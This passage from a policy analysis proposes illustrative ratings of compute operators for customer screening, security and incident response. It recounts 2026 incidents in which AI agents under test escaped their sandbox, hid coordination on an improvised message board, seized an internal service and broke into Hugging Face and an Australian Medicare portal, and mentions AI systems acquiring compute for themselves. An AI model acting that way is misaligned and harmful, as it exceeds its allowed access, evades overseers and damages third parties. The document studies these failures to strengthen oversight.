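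A more basic limitation is that ClusterMAX is designed for buyers. None of its ten categories covers whether a provider knows who its customers are or would notice a dangerous training run. Buyers want to open accounts quickly and keep their work private, so a provider that asked many questions might score worse. Buyers also care about theft and outages, so a public regulator could build on this kind of testing for security and reliability, but it would need another way to score customer screening. The ratings still have market consequences, because a provider can advertise a gold medal and a customer can choose a higher-rated competitor.

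The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, grades developers in its AI Safety Index. The index covers six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators at eight companies, and a panel of outside experts assigned letter grades. Anthropic and OpenAI received the highest overall grade, a C+. Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five received a D or D−. No company scored above a D on existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling systems more capable than people.

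The panel worked from public material and companies' answers to a voluntary questionnaire. It could not examine unreleased models, legally require staff to answer questions, or check whether a company follows its published policies. A developer that breaks its good written policy may therefore score higher than a careful one that publishes little. The grades can embarrass a company but do not restrict what it may do.

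The index also contains little information about facilities. It includes Alibaba and Google as developers, although both also rent computing power to others. The panel did not inspect their data centers, so the grades cannot show whether someone could carry a copy of a model out of one.

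## Scoring customer screening

A compute operator can unknowingly help a dangerous customer, just as a bank can unknowingly help a money launderer. Examiners have tested banks' defenses against money laundering for decades, and much of what they do would work at a data center, because both kinds of firm have to find out who their customers are. At a bank, these defenses are covered by a specialty review, which can lower the management rating. At a compute operator, customer screening should have its own component rating, since a dangerous customer may pay on time and never cause the operator a loss. No regulator issues such a rating, so the tests, measures and scale given here are illustrative.

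### What an operator has to know

An operator needs to know who each large customer is, who controls it, where it and its owners are headquartered, and whether its computing will cross a reporting threshold. Many cloud companies ask for much less. When the Commerce Department asked the industry in 2021 what it collected from new customers, commenters said that practice varied but that an email address and a payment method were normal, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024).

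Neither of these reveals who controls a customer. Suppose a Delaware company orders 20,000 accelerators. Its parent is in Singapore, and the parent's owner is in Beijing. The operator will learn about the owner only if it asks for the whole chain of ownership and checks the answer. Banks look for "beneficial owners," whom the Treasury defines as people who own at least 25 percent of a company or exercise substantial control over it. The control test matters because five allies who each own 20 percent would all fall below the ownership threshold.

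Shell companies, which have no real business and often exist to hide their owners, make the check harder. In January 2024 the Treasury began collecting ownership information from American companies, but in March 2025 it exempted companies formed in the United States. An operator therefore has to rely largely on public registries and what the customer supplies.

Resellers buy capacity in bulk and rent it to others, so an operator may see one customer where there are hundreds. Chip sellers can have a similar problem with operators. Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli* describes a Wall Street Journal investigation of INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that reportedly gained access to about 2,300 restricted Nvidia chips by renting servers in Indonesia. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after it had found its Chinese customer, but a seller that checked only the buyer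 would have seen an Indonesian company.

### Egan and Heim's scheme

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out how compute providers could adopt the know-your-customer duties that banks have.

The government would first set a threshold of total operations. Providers could calculate each customer's total from billing records. Egan and Heim suggested starting at the amount used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so that the scheme would cover only a handful of models at the time. The government would review the threshold regularly, because better algorithms let developers do more with less compute.

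A customer approaching the threshold would have to identify itself before reaching it. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and each beneficial owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identification number. It would check these against official registries. It would also ask what the compute was for and who, if anyone, the customer planned to sublet it to.

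The provider would then track the customer's compute use, with warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the checks, the provider would cut off access. The hypothetical cluster of 50,000 accelerators that reaches 10^26 operations in 58 days would trigger these warnings on about days 29 and 46, leaving the provider about 12 days after the second warning to identify the customer.

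Providers would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Signs of high risk could include being on a sanctions list, unclear funding, strong ties to a country of concern, or ordering far more compute than the leading models need. Providers would also refuse service where the law required it and keep records of what they supplied and denied.

A new unit in the Commerce Department would enforce these rules with fines and perhaps spot checks and rewards for whistleblowers. Egan and Heim wanted the fines to be large enough to hurt because of what happened in banking. American regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led to a sharp rise in reports, though it also led customers to try harder to avoid being reported.

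Banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people have evaded reporting by splitting larger sums across days and accounts, which is called "structuring." A compute customer could similarly open four accounts and use 30 percent of the threshold on each, reaching 120 percent in total without triggering a warning. A provider can catch this by linking accounts that share an owner, a payment card or a network address. But if the customer spreads its accounts over four providers, none of them can see the total.

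Egan and Heim think providers could compare customers through private set intersection, which shows two firms only the entries their lists share. Because competitors that share customer information may face antitrust problems, Egan and Heim ask the government for guidance. They also argue that providers already know about very large orders, because developers want one tightly connected cluster and usually have to negotiate with a sales team. That is true of ordinary developers, but someone determined to avoid attention might split the work into smaller orders and accept a slower and more expensive training run.

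The total can also overstate the size of the model a customer has trained. Developers run many experiments before the final training run, and Egan and Heim estimate that a project may use two to four times as much compute as the model itself required. Crossing the threshold is a good reason to ask questions, but it does not prove that the customer has trained a model of that size.

### The Commerce Department's rules

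In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made part of this compulsory by requiring American companies that rent out computing infrastructure to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure their foreign resellers did too. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* (2024) explains that each provider, including American resellers, would have needed a written identification program based on its own risks.

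Providers would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks, including the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address, according to FedScoop. This duty would have applied when a provider knew of the training or knew it was highly likely. The department left the technical definition of such a model for later.

A provider could have obtained an exemption from the identity checks by showing the department that it followed good security practices. The exemption would have worked somewhat like a good rating, since an official's favorable opinion of the provider would have relieved it of a duty.

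The department appears never to have finished the rule. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, still listed it as a proposal, based on a copy from March 2025. The reporting duty depended on Executive Order 14110, which the government has revoked. The identity checks are based on an order that President Trump issued in January 2021, so the department could revive them.

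Washington has instead approached customer screening through export controls. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned chip suppliers that a data center training AI models for companies headquartered in China was a red flag, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The bureau's remote-access rule, which took effect on November 19, 2026, requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they will go to a data center that gives companies from China or other arms-embargoed countries more than a set amount of computing capacity.

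The limit is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance," which adds up the rated speed of all the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips would exceed it. INF Tech's reported 32 racks would have totaled almost seven times the limit. The limit applies to capacity, whereas a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations applies to work done. At a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second each, those 758 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. An operator may therefore have to track both figures for the same customer.

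To show that it doesn't know of a forbidden use, a chip seller has to obtain the data center's own customer checks, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls the customers. If the data center will not or cannot answer, the government presumes that the seller knows, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The rule also deals with several ways around the limit:

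- It adds up capacity across data centers that share work over a network, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- It covers customers that train or supply models for restricted companies, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out.
- It applies if a data center changes its customers after the chips have arrived, so a clean record on the day of sale is not enough.

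Data centers that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get the license they need to continue.

The rule applies only to exported chips, so it does not cover those installed in the United States. An operator in Malaysia now has to tell its chip supplier who owns its customers, while an operator in Virginia has no equivalent duty under this rule.

The rule may also be vulnerable in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise that renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that it had supported a bill to give it power over remote access. The House passed that bill, the Remote Access Security Act, by 369 votes to 22 on January 12, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The bill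 had not become law by mid-November. Nvidia, meanwhile, will no longer sell to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*.

### From bank tests to compute tests

Federal law requires bank regulators to review a bank's anti-money-laundering controls at every full examination. Examiners start with the bank's own risk assessment, or write one if the bank has none, and use it to decide what to examine. The assessment should identify the customers, products and places that pose the highest risk of money laundering.

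A compute operator's assessment of customer risk should cover resellers, newly formed companies with large orders, and customers whose bills are paid by someone else. An examiner can compare this assessment with the capacity records before opening any customer files. If the operator calls resellers low-risk but sells them 30 percent of its accelerator-hours, the examiner has found a weakness.

Bank examiners next take a sample of customer files, with more from risky and recent accounts, and check that the bank collected the required information, verified it and identified the owners. At a compute operator, examiners should read the files of all the largest customers and a random selection of the rest. They should also repeat some of the checks from scratch, because a complete file can still contain false information. If they find an owner the operator missed, they have to decide whether a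 reasonable check would have revealed that person.

In transaction testing, examiners follow particular payments through the bank's systems. They check whether the software flagged a suspicious payment, what the analyst did about it and whether the bank reported it on time. They also review alerts that the bank closed without a report, since an analyst may have cleared them without investigating carefully.

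The compute equivalent starts with usage logs. The examiner recalculates each customer's total operations and checks that the 50 and 80 percent warnings went off when they should have. Then the examiner searches for accounts that the operator treated as separate but that share an owner or payment method. The examiner can also test the logs by comparing them with the hardware. A facility with 50,000 accelerators has 438 million accelerator-hours a year, and the operator should be able to assign every one to a customer, internal work, maintenance or idle time.

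### What examiners could count

The following measures are illustrative. Each would give examiners a number to start from but has a weakness they would need to look for.

| Measure | Calculation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Verified share | Accelerator-hours sold to customers whose controllers the operator has verified, divided by all hours sold | The operator accepts documents without checking them |
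| Reseller visibility | Resold hours for which the operator can name the final user, divided by all resold hours | The operator takes the reseller's word |
| Time to resolve an alert | Days from the alert to a recorded decision, for the typical alert and the slowest tenth | Staff close alerts without investigating |
| Missed links | Groups of related accounts that examiners find and the operator had not | The operator keeps too little data for anyone to find them |
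| Test purchases | Disguised orders by the supervisor that the operator stops or questions, divided by all such orders | Sales staff learn to recognize the testers |

The verified share has to be the percentage of compute used by verified customers, rather than the percentage of customers verified. If an operator has verified 99 of its 100 customers but the remaining customer uses 40 percent of the capacity, the verified share is 60 percent.

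The same unverified percentage represents more computation at a larger facility. The hypothetical cluster of 50,000 accelerators performs about 6.3 × 10^26 operations a year, so an unverified customer with 16 percent of it could reach 10^26 operations in that time. At a facility ten times as large, 1.6 percent would be enough. Examiners should convert the unverified share into operations and compare it with the reporting threshold.

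The right speed for resolving alerts also depends on the customer. Banks generally have 30 days to report suspicious activity after they detect it. In the earlier example, the customer would cross the threshold 12 days after the 80 percent warning, so an operator that took 30 days to resolve the alert would identify the customer too late.

Test purchases are the best check on whether the other numbers reflect how well a facility screens its customers. There is a precedent in nuclear regulation, where GAO investigators in 2007 obtained a genuine license for radioactive materials in the name of a company that existed only on paper. A supervisor's testers could set up a shell company, order through a reseller, or split an order across several accounts.

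A few test orders prove little. An operator that misses a quarter of disguised orders has about a 6 percent chance of catching ten out of ten. If it catches 30 out of 30, examiners can be fairly confident that it misses fewer than one in ten. They would probably need several years to place that many with one operator without being noticed. Test orders also suit small accounts and resellers better than frontier-scale contracts, because an unknown customer who wants to spend $50 million attracts attention anyway.

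### An illustrative scale

Full checks on every customer would be wasteful, so this scale assumes them only for customers who use more than 10^24 operations a year, which is 1 percent of the reporting threshold. "Unverified compute" means the total operations the operator ran in the past year for customers above that level whose controllers it has not verified.

| Score | Illustrative definition | Typical unverified compute, as a share of the reporting threshold |
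|---|---|---|
| 1 | The operator knows who controls its large customers, finds related accounts itself and resolves alerts in time. Examiners find only isolated errors. | Under 10% |
| 2 | The operator has minor gaps in its files or is sometimes slow, but managers are correcting this and no unidentified customer is near the threshold. | 10–50% |
| 3 | Checks on ownership or resellers are less than satisfactory, or alerts often stay open too long. An unidentified customer could come close to the threshold. | 50–100% |
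| 4 | An unidentified customer could cross the threshold or has already done so, and managers are not fixing the cause. | Over 100% |
| 5 | Screening has broken down, the records are false, or the operator knowingly serves customers whom the law bars. | No reliable figure |

The percentages are guides, and examiners would still use their judgment. Suppose 10 percent of the work at the 50,000-accelerator facility is for unverified customers. That work would be 63 percent of the threshold, which suggests a 3. If the work is for 40 unrelated companies that the operator is already checking, a 2 may be fairer. If the test purchases show that anyone can get past the sales staff with a forged certificate, a 4 would be easier to defend.

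### Objections to screening

Privacy was a leading complaint about the 2024 proposal. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, had "grave concerns" about its effect on users who value the security of sensitive personal and commercial information. Egan and Heim argue that providers can screen customers using identity documents and billing data, without opening their files. Without looking at those files, however, a provider cannot easily verify what a customer is doing, so examiners should give little credit for a form on which the customer states its purpose.

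The identity documents are also sensitive, because a list of everyone who controls a frontier AI project would interest foreign spies. Examiners should read the files at the operator's premises where possible and avoid building a central copy.

Compliance can be expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. They favor light checks for most customers and full checks only for the largest. Under the illustrative scale, full checks begin at about 700,000 accelerator-hours a year, which would cost $1.4 million at a hypothetical price of $2 an hour. Most small firms would never reach that level. A customer would need at least 100 accounts to perform 10^26 operations while keeping each account below it, and a competent operator should notice that.

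Customers might also switch to foreign providers. Commenters told the Commerce Department that foreign customers would do so, and Egan and Heim accept that the United States would eventually lose business if it acted alone. The 2026 export rule weakens this objection because American controls now cover exported chips in foreign data centers. The controls still don't cover providers whose chips fall outside American jurisdiction, so the objection will become stronger if those chips improve.

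Screening can produce immaculate files and still catch nobody. Some commenters argued that skilled attackers would evade identity checks, and ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) warned that the proposal's deficiencies would make it ineffective. Experience in banking partly supports this view, since shell companies remain a problem after decades of enforcement. A rating could make screening less effective if operators reported every unusual order to protect their score, because the useful reports would be hard to find among the rest. Test purchases and repeated checks should therefore count for more than tidy files. Insiders may also know when the files are a sham. The Senate has passed a bill that would give people who expose illegal chip exports 10 to 30 percent of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, and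 Congress could offer similar rewards to people who expose sham screening.

Some operators have no outside customers. Heim and colleagues would still apply the rules to them, but Egan and Heim think the government would probably need new legal authority to cover compute that a company uses itself. Scoring such an operator on how well it knows its only customer would be meaningless. Examiners could instead ask which team used each block of accelerator-hours, who approved the project and how close it came to the threshold. They could look for affiliates, contractors or partners that use the machines under the company's name. They could also submit a large job without approval and see whether anyone stops it. This would test whether the operator's controls could stop a misbehaving employee or an AI system trying to acquire computing power for itself, a danger that Egan and Heim mention briefly.

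## Scoring security and incident response

Customer screening doesn't prevent thieves from breaking into a facility or AI systems from escaping it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A rating of compute operators therefore also needs to include security and incident response. Security covers how hard it is to steal models from a facility or take over its machines, and how hard it is for an AI system to leave the facility's boundaries without permission. Incident response covers how quickly the operator detects, stops, reports and repairs a breach.

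As with customer screening, the tests and scales given here are illustrative. It makes sense to score security and incident response separately because a well-guarded facility can still have nobody watching the alarms. To avoid the double counting that bankers complain about in CAMELS, examiners could base the security score on tests and the response score on how staff handle incidents and drills. Security also has to be kept separate from screening, which covers customers who open accounts under false names. A thief who uses a real customer's stolen password is a security problem.

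### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for AI security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The report defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the kind of attacker a system could probably stop. The last column gives the approximate resources behind one attack.

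| Level | Attacker the system should withstand | Approximate resources |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their ordinary operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
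| SL5 | The most capable of those agencies, in operations of the highest priority | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The scale runs in the opposite direction from a bank rating, since SL5 is the best level and a 5 is the worst score.

The levels describe attackers, so operators can choose their own defenses and the definitions still apply when technology changes. But a facility that changed nothing could still drop from SL3 to SL2 if criminals acquired better tools. Nevo warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources.

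The levels apply to weights, which are only part of what a spy would want. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adapts the levels to the ideas behind a model, which can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A data center operator can do little about such leaks and can't protect copies of the weights kept elsewhere. According to *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a May 2025 talk published by the research group FAR.AI, some developers still stored weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expected this to become less common.

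### Security standards for AI data centers

Work on applying the levels to whole facilities has moved quickly in 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats frontier data centers as a distinct class of infrastructure because they hold so much value in one place and both foreign states and insiders have reason to steal it. In May, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first version of a standard for the top level, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026). The task force behind it has more than 50 participants, including AI laboratories, data center operators and chip suppliers. Its definition of SL5 covers physical security, insiders and supply chains as well as hacking, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

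The government has so far produced only drafts. In July the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which looks for gaps in AI data center security and makes basic recommendations. NIST took comments until September 25. The agenda of a NIST workshop that month also listed a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, so a supervisor may soon have several texts to choose from.

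RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for SL5 facilities that only run finished models. The design splits the system into strictly separated parts and uses links that can physically carry data in only one direction. A training facility would probably be harder to protect this way, because researchers keep changing the software and need to see the results.

RAND calls its framework for algorithmic insights "conditional rather than prescriptive" because it describes what it would take to stop a given attacker and leaves the choice of attacker to others. A supervisor would have to make that choice to decide which level a facility should reach, much as bank examiners judge capital against the risks a bank takes. A data center that runs only models whose weights are already public needs little protection against weight theft, but someone could still hijack its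 machines.

If the supervisor demanded SL5 at once, nearly every operator would probably score poorly, and the scores would not show how operators differ. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends a standard that starts with current best practice and advances in phases to defenses against sophisticated states. The supervisor could do the same with its ratings by raising the required level every few years.

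The levels have a larger gap for this purpose, because they describe attempted theft by outsiders or staff. OpenAI's agents were software the company itself was running, and they were trying to get out. Some defenses, such as strict limits on outgoing traffic, help against both dangers. But a facility that would keep out a criminal gang may still fail to contain an AI agent, so examiners would have to test containment separately.

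### What examiners could verify

An examiner can establish some things by walking around the facility, such as whether the locks work, whether the cables match the network diagram and whether staff really destroy old drives. A useful exercise is to ask for a list of every system that holds a copy of a model's weights, and then look for copies that are not on it.

Examiners can also find evidence in the operator's records. They can compare access logs with the staff roster to find people who left months ago and can still get in. They can also measure how long the operator takes to fix serious software flaws, count the exceptions managers have granted to their own rules, and check whether the operator fixed the problems found in the last test.

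The best evidence would come from independent attack tests, often called red-teaming. The supervisor would hire a team, set its budget and time, and give it a goal for each part of the component. For theft, the team might try to copy a planted file as large as a real model's weights. For misuse, it might try to run a large unauthorized job. For containment, it could place a harmless program inside a sealed environment and see whether the program can contact a server the supervisor controls.

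### Why a certificate is weaker evidence

Many data centers already hold a certificate such as ISO 27001 or an auditor's report such as SOC 2. The auditor checks that the operator has suitable controls and, in some cases, that staff followed them for several months. These checks are useful, but an auditor can confirm that every recorded visitor signed in without finding out whether a stranger could follow an employee through the door.

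A facility could pass 98 percent of an auditor's checks and still be easy to steal from, because an attacker needs only one way in. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, identifies 38 meaningfully different ways to attack a model's weights. Suppose a facility has a 98 percent chance of blocking each one. If the chances are independent, an attacker who tried all 38 would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.98³⁸, or about 54 percent. Real defenses overlap and few attackers try everything, so the true risk would be lower, but it could still be high.

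Certificates also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) concludes that establishing security once is not enough, because production environments change rapidly and ordinary mistakes open new gaps. OpenAI's test environment had several layers of protection, and the agents got through them by combining weaknesses. The company now plans to test its research systems regularly by having its own AI models attack them. Examiners could ask to see the results of such tests, but should repeat a few themselves.

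A failed test attack proves only that one team failed with the time and money it had. Ten people working for several months would be a fair test of SL3, but no supervisor will spend $1 billion to test for SL5. For the higher levels, examiners could give the testers a head start, such as an employee's account or a full network plan, and see how much further they get. Examiners would also need engineering evidence, for example a mathematical proof that a connection works as designed.

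Containment tests can be dangerous. The Hugging Face breach began during an evaluation of the models' hacking ability, for which OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. A supervisor should use a simple marker program wherever that is enough, and a capable AI agent only when the test requires one.

### Five intervals

Incident response is easier to measure than security because it leaves dates behind. An examiner needs a starting time and five intervals:

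- detection, from the moment someone or something first crosses a boundary without permission to the first warning that a competent responder would have pursued;
- containment, from that warning until the activity can no longer continue;
- notice to victims, from the warning until a responsible person at each affected organization has the facts;
- notice to government, from the warning until the proper authority has them;
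- repair, from the warning until the operator has fixed the cause and tested the fix.

Two incidents from 2026, both of which OpenAI was responsible for, show how the intervals work. The table uses the dates on which OpenAI itself identified the problem, which favors the company in the Hugging Face case. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| | Hugging Face | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
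| Start | July 11 | June 19 |
| Detection | July 19, after 8 days | By August 12, after up to 54 days |
| Containment | Began on July 20, 1 day later | No clear date |
| Notice to victim | July 20, 1 day after detection | September 10, at least 29 days after detection |
| Notice to government | OpenAI mentions none in describing its initial response | September 10 to the agency that runs the portal |

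### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents reached the public internet on July 8 and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and 13. Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. After an alert on July 19, OpenAI investigated and traced the intrusion to its own agents. It informed Hugging Face and began containment on July 20, and told the public on July 21.

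OpenAI acted within a day of identifying the problem, but it had received earlier warnings. Around May 26 an internal team noticed instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using an improvised message board. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. On July 5, after another alert, responders found that agents had taken control of an internal software service. The responders shut the service down and rebuilt it, but incident response leaders did not realize how significant the agents' messages to one another were. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7, a day before agents got out again.

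The agents used a different flaw in July, so these were not all one breach, but they were signs of the same danger. If detection dates from June 27, containment began 23 days later rather than one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) similarly describes the report as an account of warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Examiners should set the detection date from the logs, because an operator that may choose its own date will naturally choose the day it understood what was happening.

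The date containment ended is just as easy to get wrong. By July 23 OpenAI believed it had stopped all work with the family of models involved, but it later found another version still in use and stopped that on July 29. Containment therefore took ten days from the July 19 alert.

OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what to look for, so a surprise drill would be better evidence. The outside review doesn't help much in assessing the earlier warnings. A supervisor would choose which dates to examine, but OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

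### The Medicare portal

In the other case, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for an internal test when it got into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance program. It retrieved non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

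OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after searching billions of past training and evaluation runs. It did not email Services Australia, which runs the portal, until September 10. The company attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts," according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

The email went to a mailbox where members of the public report security flaws, and nobody at Services Australia noticed it for almost 36 hours. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, heard on September 15, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026). The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Some of this delay was the government's own fault, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has also asked why its systems failed to detect the intrusion in June,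 according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Still, an operator that discovers a breach of a government system should be able to find someone to telephone. Notice should therefore count only when a responsible person confirms receiving it.

Hugging Face received the fastest notice but needed it least, because it already knew about the break-in and had begun changing its credentials. Services Australia knew nothing, and its portal remained vulnerable while OpenAI checked the facts. An operator could avoid this delay by sending a short warning immediately and the details later.

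### Developers and facility owners

In both cases, OpenAI was the responsible firm because it developed the agents. It designed the tests, built the environment and received the alerts. Its account of the Hugging Face incident mentions its "public cloud environment," so another company probably owned at least some of the machines. Australia has directed its complaints about the Medicare incident at OpenAI, not at the owner of a data center.

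Examiners could score a facility's owner on what it controls: whether it keeps network logs, can cut off a tenant's outgoing traffic quickly, can reach the tenant at any hour and requires tenants to report incidents. The owner shouldn't get a poor rating merely because a tenant lost control of an agent. If a developer runs its own facility, the score would also cover the test environment. This division is fair, but a rating that applied only to facility owners would have missed most of what went wrong in these two cases.

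### Reporting deadlines

Existing rules indicate how quickly a government can expect to hear about a breach. The table compares several that apply to critical infrastructure or large companies.

| Rule | Deadline | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| American defense contractors | 72 hours after discovery | In force |
| Companies listed in the United States | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material | In force |
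| American banks, to their regulator | 36 hours after determining that a serious incident has occurred | In force |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | 72 hours after reasonably believing that an incident has occurred, 24 hours after paying a ransom | Not yet in force |
| European Union's NIS2 directive, which covers cloud and data center providers | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | In force through national laws |
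| Australian critical infrastructure | 12 hours for incidents with a significant impact, 72 for lesser ones | In force |

The deadlines for contractors and listed companies still apply alongside CIRCIA, as Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* points out. CIRCIA would reach much further, covering about 316,000 organizations in 16 sectors, according to an estimate of the 2024 proposal by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is writing the rule. The agency missed its September target for publishing the final rule and sent it to the White House for review on October 1, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The National Law Review expects the rule to take effect in early 2027 (*CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*, 2026).

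Information technology is one of the 16 sectors, so the rule will probably cover large compute operators. But it requires a company to report incidents that it experiences itself. OpenAI might have had to report the July incident, because the agents also compromised its own systems. The rule probably would not have made OpenAI report an agent's visit to someone else's portal.

These deadlines also run from the time a firm discovers an incident or decides that it is serious, so they do not speed up detection. In the Medicare case, a 72-hour deadline starting on August 12 would have brought the notice forward by 26 days but would not have shortened the 54 days before that date. An incident response score could cover both periods, which is a good reason to have one even where a deadline exists.

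Rules for AI developers tend to allow more time. California gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model.

Australia may go further because of the Medicare incident. On November 10, its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* reports that the government will require AI companies to report immediately when their models go rogue. But the recommendation is only that officials consider time-bound reporting, and it creates no duty or starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

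### An illustrative scale for security

The scale rates a facility against the level the supervisor has set for it. "Testers" means an independent team with roughly the same resources as the attacker used to define that level.

| Score | Illustrative definition | Typical test result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The facility meets its required level with something to spare. The operator finds most weaknesses itself and fixes them promptly. | Testers fail, and staff notice the attempt |
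| 2 | The facility meets its required level. It has moderate weaknesses, but other defenses make up for them and managers are correcting them. | Testers get past a single defense and no further |
| 3 | Security is less than satisfactory for what the facility holds, or fixes are often late. | Testers get past several defenses but do not reach their goal |
| 4 | An attacker of the kind the facility should withstand could steal a model or take over much of the computing power, or an AI agent could get out. Managers are not resolving this. | Testers reach at least one goal |
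| 5 | The operator has lost control of who or what can enter or leave, or its security records are false. | Testers succeed with far fewer resources than the level assumes |

Examiners should base the score on the weakest of the three parts, since excellent protection against theft does not make up for an environment that agents can leave. They would still need judgment. If testers reach a goal through a previously unknown flaw, and the operator fixes it within a day and finds every similar flaw, a 3 may be fairer than a 4.

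An operator could also pass by preparing for the test. Examiners should vary the timing and the goals, and let few people at the facility know when a test is under way. Someone in authority must know. Otherwise, a guard might call the police or a responder might shut down a customer's training run.

### An illustrative scale for incident response

This component's time limits apply to serious incidents, such as theft of weights, hijacking of a large amount of computing power, or an AI agent's unauthorized access to another organization. The containment limit for a score of 1 follows OpenAI's new goals. The company wants its monitoring system to alert staff within 30 minutes of flagging worrying activity, and expects staff to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

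| Score | Illustrative definition | Detection | Containment | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Staff find serious incidents themselves, stop them and fix the cause. Surprise drills confirm this. | 1 day | 1 hour | 24 hours |
| 2 | There are minor delays, but staff pursue important alerts and managers learn from mistakes. | 3 days | 1 day | 72 hours |
| 3 | Staff misread some important alerts, or notices are often late or incomplete. | 2 weeks | 3 days | 1 week |
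| 4 | Staff let dangerous activity continue after clear warnings, or victims usually find out first. Managers are not fixing the causes. | Longer | Longer | Longer |
| 5 | The operator cannot stop serious incidents, or it hides them. | No reliable figure | No reliable figure | No reliable figure |

Like nuclear regulators' performance indicators, these limits could miss dangers that nobody expected, so they should guide the examiner and not decide the score.

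Examiners would still need to use judgment, as the two OpenAI cases show. In the Hugging Face case, detection after eight days suggests a 3 and notice within a day suggests a 1. But the June 27 decision to let the evaluation continue suggests a 4, as does Hugging Face finding the intrusion first. In the Medicare case, the detection and notice times both suggest a 4. Neither case alone would determine the score, because an examiner would look at how a firm handled all its incidents and drills over a year.

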